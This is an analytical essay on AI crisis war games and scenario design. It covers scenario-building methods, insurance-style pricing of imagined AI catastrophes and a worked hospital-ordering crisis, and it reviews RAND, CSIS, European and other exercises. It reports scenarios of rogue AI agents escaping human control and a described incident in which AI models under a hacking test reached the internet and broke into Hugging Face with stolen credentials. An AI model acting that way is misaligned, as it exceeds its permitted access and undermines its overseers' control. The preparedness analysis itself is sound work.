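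The writers of an AI exercise could start with a sentence that does not mention AI, such as "ten hospitals have run out of a drug although the factory is working normally". They then ask what must have happened the day before, and the day before that. If someone first suggests a hacker, the others can rule out hackers and ask again, which pushes the group towards failures of interacting AI agents.

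### Combining ordinary failures

Scenario writers can also combine familiar problems. The Climate Centre's *Stress-testing systems*, a guide to compound and cascading risks, has users define the system before choosing what will strain it. This order makes sense because whether two problems make each other worse depends on what connects them.

Ten ordinary failures give 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, too many to rehearse. The best pairs for a scenario are those in which one failure removes the remedy for the other. A cloud outage and a faulty AI agent are each manageable alone, but not together if the only list of people who can switch off the agent is stored in that cloud.

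Such connections also make a combination more likely than it first appears. If two independent failures each happen on one day in 100, they coincide on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If one failure triggers the other in half of cases, both occur on at least one day in 200.

The Bank of England's *General Insurance Stress Test 2025* announced a single scenario with several events. In the live version, these included a cyberattack, a global financial downturn, American earthquakes and hurricanes, and a British windstorm. According to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026), the 25 insurers kept the capital they needed but relied heavily on reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves) and on help from their parent groups. Testing one disaster at a time might have made that support look safer than it is, because other disasters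 would not have been drawing on it.

### Changing the assumptions

*Developing Scenarios for the Insurance Industry* (Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, 2021) describes scenarios as stories about how the future might develop, based on a coherent set of assumptions. Scenario writers who write down their assumptions can reverse them one at a time and see whether the story still works.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is unusually open about how its scenarios were built. The method has five steps: name a threat to national security, describe a plausible situation, work out how the government could detect it, work out how it could respond, and look for gaps. Wasil and colleagues first stated five assumptions: AI might speed up AI research, gain dangerous abilities, become goal-directed, advance faster than the techniques for controlling it, and acquire goals its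 developers cannot control. They required only that these be plausible, and accepted that some of the threats would be much less likely if all five were false.

Wasil and colleagues considered scenarios in which an AI escapes control, someone steals a powerful model, or someone uses a model to make biological weapons. These threats led them to look for gaps largely at AI developers, and they recommended regular interviews with developers' staff, auditors inside the companies and better protection for the models. These may be good ideas, but they would not help much if the trouble came from fifty hospitals using an ordinary product correctly. That crisis could happen even if all five assumptions were false, so anyone who started from them would be unlikely to find it.

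Scenario writers can vary a number as easily as a belief. For example, they can change how much spare capacity the supplier has or how many organisations use the same forecast. If a small change turns a nuisance into a disaster, the organisers have found something to investigate before they invite players.

### Dark speculation

None of these methods shows which invented disaster deserves the most attention. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that one group should write catastrophes and a separate group should price them. The procedure has six steps:

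1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit organisation or an insurer, writes one detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely the catastrophe is over a set period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch real events and update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually happened.
4. The agency combines the figures into an overall estimate of risk.
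5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes a new story, and the process starts again.

Each story needs actors (people, machines or nature), actions, and events in causal order. The most useful stories also have a pivotal event that a different decision would have prevented. A tabletop exercise needs such an event too, because without one the players have nothing to decide.

The mathematics comes from insurance. If N catastrophes happen in a period and cost Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N. If one kind of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average, at an average cost of ξ, the expected yearly loss is λξ.

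Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that only God knows. An estimate can cover only the first two classes:

expected loss = λ(observed) × ξ(observed) + λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined)

Each new story moves an event out of the unknown class and into the imagined one. An analyst who doesn't speculate might still think of an imagined catastrophe, with probability π. On average, this analyst's estimate is too low by

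(1 − π)λξ

for each kind of imagined catastrophe.

Suppose a disaster would cost $240 billion and underwriters expect it once in 1,000 years. The expected loss is $240 million a year. If an analyst has a one-in-four chance of having thought of the disaster, their estimate would leave out an average of $180 million of that annual loss.

The yearly loss varies widely around its average. If σ² is the variance of the cost of one event, the variance of the yearly loss is λ(σ² + ξ²). (One equation in the paper's main text omits the square on ξ, but the proof in the appendix includes it.) Even if the disaster always costs $240 billion, so that σ is zero, the standard deviation is about $7.6 billion, more than 30 times the expected yearly loss. A government that budgeted for the average would have almost none of the money it needed when the disaster came.

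The procedure continues as long as the benefits of another round (better estimates, ideas for prevention and options kept open) outweigh the resources it takes. Carpenter and colleagues expect speculation to help most in the early rounds, before other analysts start to notice the same dangers.

Much of the apparent advantage comes from how the model defines error. It measures the analyst's mistake against the speculators' own estimate, so leaving out an imagined disaster always counts as a mistake. If the true expected loss is $10 million a year and the underwriters say $240 million, ignoring the disaster produces an error of $10 million, while including it produces one of $230 million. Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation beats none as long as it generates new scenarios, but that is true only if the prices are roughly right.

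They do consider exaggeration, and guard against it by keeping the writers and the underwriters apart, so that the underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability. They also allow for errors in the estimated cost, but assume they average out to zero. That assumption is hard to check for a disaster that has never happened.

For interaction failures, a more serious problem is that the basic model treats catastrophes as unrelated. It assumes that one disaster does not make another more likely and that the total is the sum of the parts. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real disasters can arrive in bursts and trigger each other, and think the model could be adapted. But if underwriters price a power cut and a payments failure separately, nobody has priced the risk of both happening on the same day, leaving shops unable to take cards or cash.

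### A yearly call for AI disasters

Once a year, the US Treasury publishes a scenario for an invented terrorist attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. This exercise, known as a data call, is part of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that the government would share extreme losses with insurers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) suggests that the US government copy the exercise for AI.

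In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia at roughly the same time as a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives the crash site's coordinates and assumes the cloud service returns within 168 hours. Insurers estimate their total losses, whether these would exceed their deductible (the part of the claims they must cover before the government helps), and how much the government would then owe. An outside company collects the answers and passes them to the Treasury without the insurers' names.

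Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of those required to respond do so. By one estimate, more than 700 companies took part in 2017. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit point out that existing AI war games do not produce systematic estimates of loss, and that insurers have the staff and working habits to produce them.

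They also acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might spread worldwide and set off others, so a call on that scale might look nothing like the present one. They answer that much of the damage would be of kinds that insurers already estimate, that people in 2001 also thought terrorism was uninsurable, and that nobody can know until someone tries. A trial seems worthwhile given the low cost.

But the Treasury's call covers only cost, and the 2025 procedure also needs likelihood. One earlier scenario, about nuclear power plants, involved a cost of more than $240 billion. A disaster costing $240 billion would average $2.4 billion a year if it were expected once a century, but $24 million a year if it were expected once every 10,000 years. The essay argues that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears about AI, but that could hardly happen unless the call also covered likelihood.

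Insurers would also miss harm that nobody has insured. If hospitals turn patients away but no building burns and no contract is broken, the claims could be small. At one scenario a year, covering the 45 pairs of ordinary failures mentioned earlier would take 45 years.

### Severe but plausible

Supervisors often ask for scenarios that are "severe yet plausible". *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection* (Mokinski, 2017) defines a scenario as severe if one would expect it to do damage in the stress test, and plausible if its probability is not negligible. Making a scenario more severe usually makes it less plausible.

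When there are data, a computer can search for the scenario. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) use the statistical distribution of variables such as share prices and interest rates to define a set of plausible scenarios, then search that set for the one with the worst loss. One can also fix the loss and look for the most plausible scenario that causes it, which is a mathematical form of reverse stress testing.

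Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir (2020) describe fitting the distribution to historical data. This works for exchange rates, but there is no comparable history of failures among AI agents, so a computer search would either treat such a failure as impossible or rely on someone's guess at its probability.

Scenario writers have to judge plausibility step by step. For each decision in the story, they can ask someone who does that job whether a person in that position would make it with the information available. This works well for single steps but poorly for the whole chain. If a story has eight steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole story is only 17%. Yet added detail tends to make a story more convincing.

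For the same reason, nobody should give much weight to the probability of one exact scenario. The chance that terrorists will hit those particular data centres in Virginia is close to zero, but the chance that something will destroy an important group of data centres is higher. Players need the details to make decisions, while the underwriters should price the whole class of similar events.

### Fifty hospitals and one forecast

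The following invented exercise has no attacker and no faulty agent. Fifty hospitals each use one unit a day of a drug that patients take for months, so demand hardly changes. Each hospital holds ten days' stock and leaves its ordering to an AI agent, and all the agents come from the same provider. The only supplier makes 60 units a day, ten more than the hospitals use, and keeps no reserve. It fills orders first come, first served and delivers every evening.

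A supervisor of hospitals requires each of them to hold seven days' stock of a drug. Any hospital that ends a day with less must report the shortfall and stop accepting new patients for the drug.

One morning the agents read a forecast that gives a 30% chance of a shortage. The forecast is fair, although production never falls. Every agent raises its target from 10 days' stock to 14. A careful human buyer might do the same, and if only one hospital had done it, the supplier could have delivered the four extra units that evening.

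Together the hospitals want 50 × 4 = 200 extra units. The supplier has ten spare units a day, so it needs 20 days to provide them. The table shows what each party can see at the start of each turn. The last column applies if the players made the worst choice available in the second turn, which was to order every hospital to hold 30 days' stock.

| | Turn 1: day 1 | Turn 2: evening of day 4 | Turn 3: evening of day 12 |
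|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital | The forecast and its own order for 5 units | Its own stock: 11 days in 48 hospitals, 6 days in two | Its own stock: 20 days or more in 19 hospitals, 6 days in 31 |
| Supplier | Orders for 250 units instead of the usual 50 | 160 units still owed, factory running normally | 880 units still owed, factory running normally |
| Health ministry | Nothing unusual | Reports that two hospitals are turning new patients away | Reports from 31 hospitals |
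| AI provider | Fifty agents working correctly | No errors, but many late deliveries | No errors, and later deliveries |
| Supervisor | No breach of the seven-day rule | Two breaches | 31 breaches |

In turn 1, the supplier makes the most important decision, perhaps without realising it. If it fills orders as they arrive, on the first evening 12 hospitals each get all five units they ordered and the other 38 get nothing. It could instead send every hospital one unit a day and share out the ten spare units in rotation. Each hospital would then get an extra unit every fifth day and reach 14 days' stock on day 20, and none would end a day with less than ten days' stock.

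The AI provider could get the same result by spreading the increase over 20 days. But it would have to learn from the supplier how much spare capacity there is, and the supplier would have to learn from the provider that the orders were for stock and not for patients. A facilitator should let the players find this out by asking, and note how long it takes.

**Turn 2.** Suppose the supplier has kept to its usual rule. The last two hospitals in the queue are down to six days' stock and have closed to new patients. The fifty hospitals together hold 540 units, 40 more than before the alarm, but the closures look to the ministry like the start of the predicted shortage.

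The ministry's best move is to ask for that total. The organisers should have the number ready but share it only if a player asks, because they want to learn whether anyone thinks to ask and has the authority to collect it. A neighbour could also lend each of the two hospitals one unit, which would bring them back to seven days. Even if nobody acts, the supplier's next delivery brings both hospitals back up to 11 days.

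Several natural responses would not help or would make the problem worse. The supervisor could investigate the two hospitals, but they ordered exactly what the others did and were last in the queue. The provider could switch off its agents, as players might want to do in an exercise about a rogue AI, but this would not cancel the 160 units already on order. If the provider's next forecast counts late deliveries as new evidence of a shortage, the agents will raise their targets again because of a delay they caused.

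The ministry's most harmful choice is to order every hospital to build up 30 days' stock, although this would sound the most responsible at a press conference. After that order, each agent asks for another 16 units the next morning, or 800 in all.

**Turn 3.** The supplier now takes about two weeks to fill that one morning's orders. By the evening of day 12, eighteen hospitals hold 23 days' stock each and one holds 20, while 31 have six days left and have closed to new patients. If nothing changes, ten hospitals will run out on day 18, when the other forty will have 17 days' stock each.

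The players still have six days to prevent that. Moving 31 units from the full hospitals would reopen all the others. The ministry could withdraw its order, and the 18 best-stocked hospitals would then buy nothing for nine days. Or the supplier could start sending each hospital one unit a day and give the ten spare units to those with the least. Each remedy requires someone to accept that distribution is causing the shortage, even though 31 hospitals are reporting low stocks and the supplier owes 880 units.

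Organisers can change the numbers without rewriting the story. The time needed to fill the extra orders is the number of hospitals times the extra days of stock, divided by the supplier's spare units per day. With ten hospitals instead of fifty, the first wave takes four days. With 40 spare units a day, it takes five. With no spare units, the extra orders are never filled. A version in which the forecast comes true and production falls is also worth running, because players may otherwise learn to ignore every alarm.

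A supply manager would recognise much of this scenario as panic buying, so it is not a black swan. What players find also depends on how the author assumes the supplier rations. If the supplier shares its output equally, even the ministry's order for 30 days' stock leaves no hospital short, though it takes 100 days to fill. Players could then conclude that large stocks are harmless, whereas the version above would lead them to conclude that large stocks are dangerous. The organisers would have to ask real suppliers how they ration before drawing either lesson.

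## What did officials do when the simulated crisis came from AI?

Players can end the hospital crisis without blaming anyone, but in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which simulates 26 deaths in Los Angeles, players could hardly choose a response before deciding who was to blame.

Smith and colleagues held the four runs over two months, starting in spring 2025, with very different groups. In the table, "principals" are the most senior officials, such as former deputy secretaries of government departments.

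| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Eleven of the 17 officials who took part were in the fourth run, the only one made up entirely of officials. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts. Much of the evidence about what officials would do therefore comes from analysts playing officials. Smith and colleagues often report how many runs a point came up in, but not which ones. Points that came up in all four runs are the safest guide to what officials would do, because they came up in the all-official run too.

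The players discussed courses of action that their imaginary staffs had prepared, so they did not have to invent every option themselves. The organisers made small changes to these options and to the scenario between runs.

### Who was behind the attack?

At the first meeting, the players learned that similar attacks had struck around the world. The suspects were China, terrorists and a rogue AI. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and worried about what China might do next in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks.

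A government cannot easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If the players thought there was a 60% chance that China was responsible and mobilised against it, there would be a 40% chance that they were confronting a country whose help they needed.

That was a reason to wait, but players also feared further attacks. In all four runs they wanted to know whether more were coming, and they said that not knowing would make them more likely to respond aggressively and to take preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

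Attribution dominated partly because of the script. Smith and colleagues had listed uncertainty about the attacker as one of the decisions for the first turn and offered several suspects. The finding that the best responses were incompatible is more informative, because that would remain a problem however the question of attribution came up.

In the second turn, the organisers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A real government might never get such a clear answer. The players then tried to work out the agents' motives, which was hard because the agents did not communicate. Some wanted to understand the psychology of a rogue AI well enough to talk to it. All four groups wanted to attack the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

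*Red Kraken* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a real incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models found internet access during a test of their hacking abilities. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed what its models had done. In a case like this, the developer may be the quickest to identify the attacker, but no group in RAND's table of players represented AI developers.

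### Measures that suit any attacker

Players could not identify the attacker in the first turn, so they looked for "no-regret" measures, steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and for military command and communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

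These measures are "no regret" only in the sense that they do not depend on who the attacker is. A government could still regret some of them, because isolating a data centre might cut off a hospital or a payment system that depends on it. The players recognised that emergency action would have economic and social side effects, and asked for estimates that nobody could give them.

The measures are also designed for crises caused by an attacker. Better cyberdefences would not help the village that navigation apps filled with cars.

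### What the players could not do

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the United States could do it on a large scale. Nobody knew which machines were most at risk. Players fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors to decide which infrastructure to protect or unplug, but that list is little help in choosing between facilities in the same sector, such as two power stations.

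Selective shutdown would also require the cooperation of foreign manufacturers, since many of the robots might come from abroad. Some players argued that the off switch would have to be a physical part of the machine, presumably because a compromised machine might not respond to a command sent over the network. In the two runs that also discussed what anyone could have done beforehand, players worried that building such switches into many connected products could threaten security and civil rights.

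Smith and colleagues give enough detail to show how widely several of the other concerns were shared:

| What players wanted or discussed | Runs |
|---|---|
| A way to counterattack a rogue AI | All four |
| Backups for critical infrastructure, such as finance, food and health care | All four |
| International cooperation against a rogue AI, including with China | All four |
| AI tools to defend against AI attacks (at least some players) | All four |
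| A plan for communicating with the public | Two |
| Communications that a rogue AI could not compromise | One |

All four groups proposed responses that required coordinating with companies, foreign governments and civil society, but players in only one run pointed out that the rogue agents had probably compromised much of the world's telephone and internet infrastructure. The other groups' plans may have depended on the networks they were trying to shut down.

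Players also wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, find out who owned it, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They asked for ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis. They also wanted a private channel for talking to China about rogue AI, and they wanted officials on both sides to have used it already.

Smith and colleagues list five playbooks, or plans agreed in advance, that players wanted. These would cover public messaging, rapid diplomacy, the selective shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure, continuing AI research during a cyberattack, and rules of engagement for a kind of opponent the United States had never faced.

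Players disagreed about what the public should do, which would make the public messaging plan hard to write. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes might destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. Neither of the two groups that discussed this agreed on an answer, but both thought the government would need to communicate effectively whatever it decided.

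### A crisis caused by the government's own favourite

RAND Europe ran the European exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced criminals who were using the fictional FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and there was little doubt about who was responsible. Shamir and colleagues do not report attribution as a main issue, which supports the view that it mattered in Robot Insurgency partly because of the script.

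The government had publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer. Any action against the company would mean admitting that the government had failed to oversee it, and would harm a business the country considered a strategic asset.

In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use, because criminals could switch to the other model.

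Shamir and colleagues count six issues that dominated the discussions, but list seven:

- when a growing number of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis and stops being a routine problem
- whether to act against a company that the state has promoted
- how to manage a model's risks when nobody outside the company can reliably assess them
- how to prevent misuse of an open-weight model
- how to protect critical infrastructure, with proposals that ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on important systems
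- how to use the attention and money that a crisis brings to make lasting improvements
- whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries

The officials' priorities followed from these arguments. They wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, because without them they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also wanted reviews of how exposed national infrastructure was, since nobody could decide what to protect first without them. Other priorities were independent experts who could evaluate AI models, specific advice for the organisations most at risk, and international arrangements that could start working quickly.

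The last priority was a regular flow of information from developers to government. Shamir and colleagues suggest that public funding and government contracts would give officials leverage to obtain it. However, in the scenario, the funding had made the government reluctant to act against FlowGPT's developer, and it would provide no leverage over a foreign or unfunded company that released an open-weight model.

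The threshold is a more promising idea, but much depends on what it measures. A threshold based on the number of cyberattacks would miss the hospital crisis, which involves none. One based on consequences, such as the number of hospitals turning patients away, would catch both kinds of crisis without anyone having to know the cause.

### Claims that nobody could check

Some exercises began with a claim about AI rather than visible damage. In *Two Moonshots*, the intelligence community told American players that China had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had built something it considered AGI and asked the US government for direct support.

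*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. Players had to judge whether either claim was credible. The company's claim was especially awkward because the company wanted something from the government and presumably knew far more about its system than the officials did. The Europeans were in much the same position with FlowGPT's developer, although there had been no attack in the Two Moonshots scenario.

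The players' choices also depended on their own beliefs. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to slow China's progress or accelerate America's. Those most worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players disagreed about how much time they had because they had different ideas of what AGI was. Those who believed the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

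The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, also built its exercise around uncertainty. Its report *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025 at which players received ambiguous intelligence that an AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure followed, and then the possibility that China had achieved AGI. Some players represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, while others played foreign governments, including China's. Opposing sides could therefore disagree, which was not possible with RAND's single committee.

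The teams argued about how to verify the intelligence, how forcefully to respond, how to contain the problem and what the law would allow. The institute's account omits the teams' decisions, so it is weak evidence of how people would act. It quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and he added that it seemed impossible to write one that would cover them all. His second point is a good reason to keep a plan short, specifying who decides but leaving the response open, although RAND's players wanted detailed plans.

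A third RAND scenario, *Viral Uplift*, involved a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while several countries and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants. Players argued about whether AI had made existing biological threats worse or had changed them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. This second disagreement resembles the problem with FlowGPT, since restricting one model has limited value if another is freely available.

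The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. That is a sensible response to a pandemic, but public health officials would probably also have asked for it if a natural virus had caused the outbreak.

### Companies as suppliers, and a machine as the enemy

*Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April. Army leaders met 14 senior executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. In the scenario, an adversary used AI during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific to attack Army networks continuously, changing its methods faster than human defenders could react.

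The Army treated the executives as suppliers by asking which existing AI tools could help. In RAND's scenarios, a company might instead be the source of the problem or the only one with the information to solve it. An executive describing a defensive product has no reason to reveal how the company would behave if its own model were causing the damage. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said he left with 19 points for improvement, none of which was a specific product.

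AI companies also hold their own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives are privately preparing for the political backlash after an AI catastrophe, which is a different problem from ending the catastrophe.

In a CSIS exercise on 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played Washington in a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing in place of a human opponent. CSIS had trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI or information, such as logistics software and sensors. A side needed three more tokens than its opponent to win a target.

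In the first move, the Americans spread their tokens between old and new targets, while Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. In the second, the Americans protected the main transport hubs but neglected commercial services. Red Kraken attacked ports again, along with the software and technology companies that connect shippers to the military. In the third, it attacked undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, corrupting the information used to make decisions rather than disrupting transport directly as it had before.

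CSIS takes this as evidence that an adaptive attacker can find neglected weaknesses, but the game's rules made that result likely. Suppose each side had 30 tokens to place on ten equally valuable targets, the attacker could see the defence before moving, and winning a target took three more tokens than the defender had placed there. If the defender put three tokens on each target, the attacker would need six to win one and could win five. Any other arrangement would leave at most 15 tokens on the five weakest targets, so the attacker could take all five with at most 30. The attacker could therefore win at least half the targets however the defender placed its tokens.

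The exercise also does not establish that Red Kraken behaves like Beijing, as CSIS suggests it does. That would require comparing its choices with what Chinese leaders or human experts on China would have done. An agent trained on past attacks on ports may attack ports because of that training.

### Which gaps keep coming back?

These exercises used different crises, and their organisers wanted different things from them:

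| Exercise | What started the crisis | What players argued about or looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | A cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents | Who was responsible, and how to shut machines down |
| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | China's AGI programme, then an American company's claim | Whether the claims were true, and how much time remained |
| Viral Uplift (Shenk and colleagues) | The accidental release of an AI-generated virus | Whether to restrict models or pursue dangerous groups |
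| FlowGPT (Shamir and colleagues) | Criminals using a government-backed model | When to declare a crisis, and how to treat the developer |
| Loss of control (Institute for Security and Technology) | Ambiguous signs of trouble at an AI laboratory | Whether the intelligence was right |
| Taiwan crisis (CSIS) | Chinese cyberattacks on transport | Which targets to defend |
| Army exercise (U.S. Army) | AI-driven attacks on military networks | Which existing tools could help |

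The government's inability to judge an AI system for itself was the gap that recurred across the most varied scenarios. Players needed this ability to identify a rogue agent, assess China's plans, test an American company's claim and check what FlowGPT's developer told them. They lacked it whether or not there had been an attack, so the gap probably does not depend on one scenario writer's choice of villain.

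Poor links with companies are almost as common. American players wanted a framework for working with AI developers in *Two Moonshots* and help from the owners of machines and networks in Robot Insurgency. The Europeans wanted developers to share more information. Officials in both Robot Insurgency and the FlowGPT exercises also wanted international channels that already worked, and neither group knew which infrastructure to protect first.

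Other findings depend heavily on the scenario the organisers wrote. Identifying the attacker mattered most when the organisers withheld the attacker's identity, disease surveillance mattered most when the scenario included the release of a virus, and the treatment of a national champion mattered most when the scenario gave the government one. Such findings can be useful only to a government that expects that particular crisis.

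Even the findings that recur across exercises are less independent than the number of exercises suggests, because RAND was involved in four of the seven and its American reports share several authors. In *Robot Insurgency*, notetakers specifically recorded the capabilities and playbooks that players seemed to need, and an exercise that looks for gaps will seldom conclude that the government has everything it needs. Another RAND report, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), was designed to guide officials through decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks, and it also recommends more government expertise in AI and more resilient infrastructure. Players may have confirmed what specialists already thought, which has some value, rather than discovered new gaps.

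The published reports also cover only part of RAND's work. The three American reports described here cover 20 sessions, but RAND had held 52 by October 2025, according to Rich Girven of RAND. Those sessions used nine scenarios and totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session at two hours a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of sessions.

### Did any crisis start with agents that worked as intended?

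None of the seven exercises simulated a crisis caused by many AI agents that had each done their job. Robot Insurgency involved many AI agents, but humans had lost control of them. The virus in *Viral Uplift* escaped by accident, but it was dangerous in itself, and officials could try to contain it. Players in Robot Insurgency came close to the problem of interaction failures when they asked for a way to distinguish an accident from an attack, but they were asking about the behaviour of an AI agent that had carried out a cyberattack. Girven mentions economic disruption among RAND's other scenarios, so one of those may come closer.

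The closest published example was a workshop on what AI might be like in 2030, not a crisis exercise. About 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended it in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe how the organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition into 30 possible futures, then selected five.

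In one of these, called "Precarious Precipice", AI has become very capable and people can mostly control it. Widespread automation could still create weaknesses through "unanticipated interactions among AI agents", especially in critical systems. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recognise that this can happen even if every user fully controls their own AI system.

The workshop discussion mostly covered other subjects, including job losses, disinformation, social isolation and military competition. When participants discussed how several agents might behave together, they described "autonomous agent collusion" as a new means of attack. When they considered a different future, in which AI progress stalls, they warned that many organisations might depend on the same AI systems, but the summary lists the resulting weak points as possible targets for adversaries. Security officials were prominent among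 the participants, and they may have looked for an adversary even where a problem could arise without one.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota also list "no regrets" policies. Two of them, better monitoring of AI incidents and coordinated emergency plans, would help with an interaction failure. But governments could regret a third, the widespread adoption of reliable AI tools, because extensive adoption is a source of weakness in the "Precarious Precipice" scenario.

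Long before anyone built AI agents, the sociologist Charles Perrow studied industrial accidents and described how serious failures can arise in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone understands it. RAND, which runs the best-known AI exercises, quotes Perrow at the start of a paper about the integration of AI into the economy and government.

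Only some of what players requested would help in the hospital crisis. Inspecting the ordering agents or shutting them down would not solve the problem, and there would be nobody to deter. Backup systems and direct contacts with companies would help, provided that officials called the drug supplier as well as the AI provider. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which draws partly on five other RAND exercises, recommends that even small companies keep an inventory of where they use AI. If hospitals kept and shared such inventories, a ministry could discover on the first day that all fifty used the same ordering agent.

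Organisers could test this by changing one inject in Robot Insurgency. The first turn would stay the same, with deaths in Los Angeles and machines failing across the country. A week later, investigators would report that nobody had broken into any system and no agent had escaped its owner's control. Vehicles, pumps and power systems had followed their instructions, but each had reacted to changes that the others caused. The players would then have to decide which connections to cut without making the failures worse, and a notetaker could record how long they kept asking who did it.

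## What can be learned from playing the same game many times?

If RAND changed that inject and ran Robot Insurgency once, it would learn how one group reacted to learning that there was no attacker. Organisers would have to repeat the exercise with different people to find out whether officials usually keep looking for a culprit. One of the largest published analyses of repeated play covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. Another team has run an exercise based on the AI 2027 forecast more than 30 times.

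### From free role-play to fixed rules

Intelligence Rising goes back to July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried an AI role-play with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, this three-person session "did not end well".

For the next two years, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the loose version described earlier. Players broke up technology companies, spied on rivals and lured away their researchers. Avin and colleagues asked them to be realistic but not timid. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. This makes surprises possible, but it also means the organisers' instructions partly determine how often strange things happen.

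The games were hard to compare because players had so much freedom. In September 2019 the designers and some new collaborators spent five days in Oxford turning the role-play into a tabletop game with rules. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, in which two teams play states and two play multinational technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to its moves without knowing the others', and the facilitator then works out the results of all the moves together.

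A team can take only two policy actions per turn, so its leaders have to decide what deserves their attention. The team also divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which discoveries have to come before others. Its actions change its scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget, which the facilitator uses to decide whether later actions succeed.

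In an early version of the game, dice determined whether research projects succeeded. Each company or government had limited units of "talent" and rolled one die for each unit it assigned to a project. As an invented example, suppose that a project succeeds if any die shows a six. A laboratory that assigns one unit has a 17% chance of success each turn, and one that assigns four has a 52% chance. Hiring a rival's researchers would therefore speed up a laboratory's own research and slow down the rival's.

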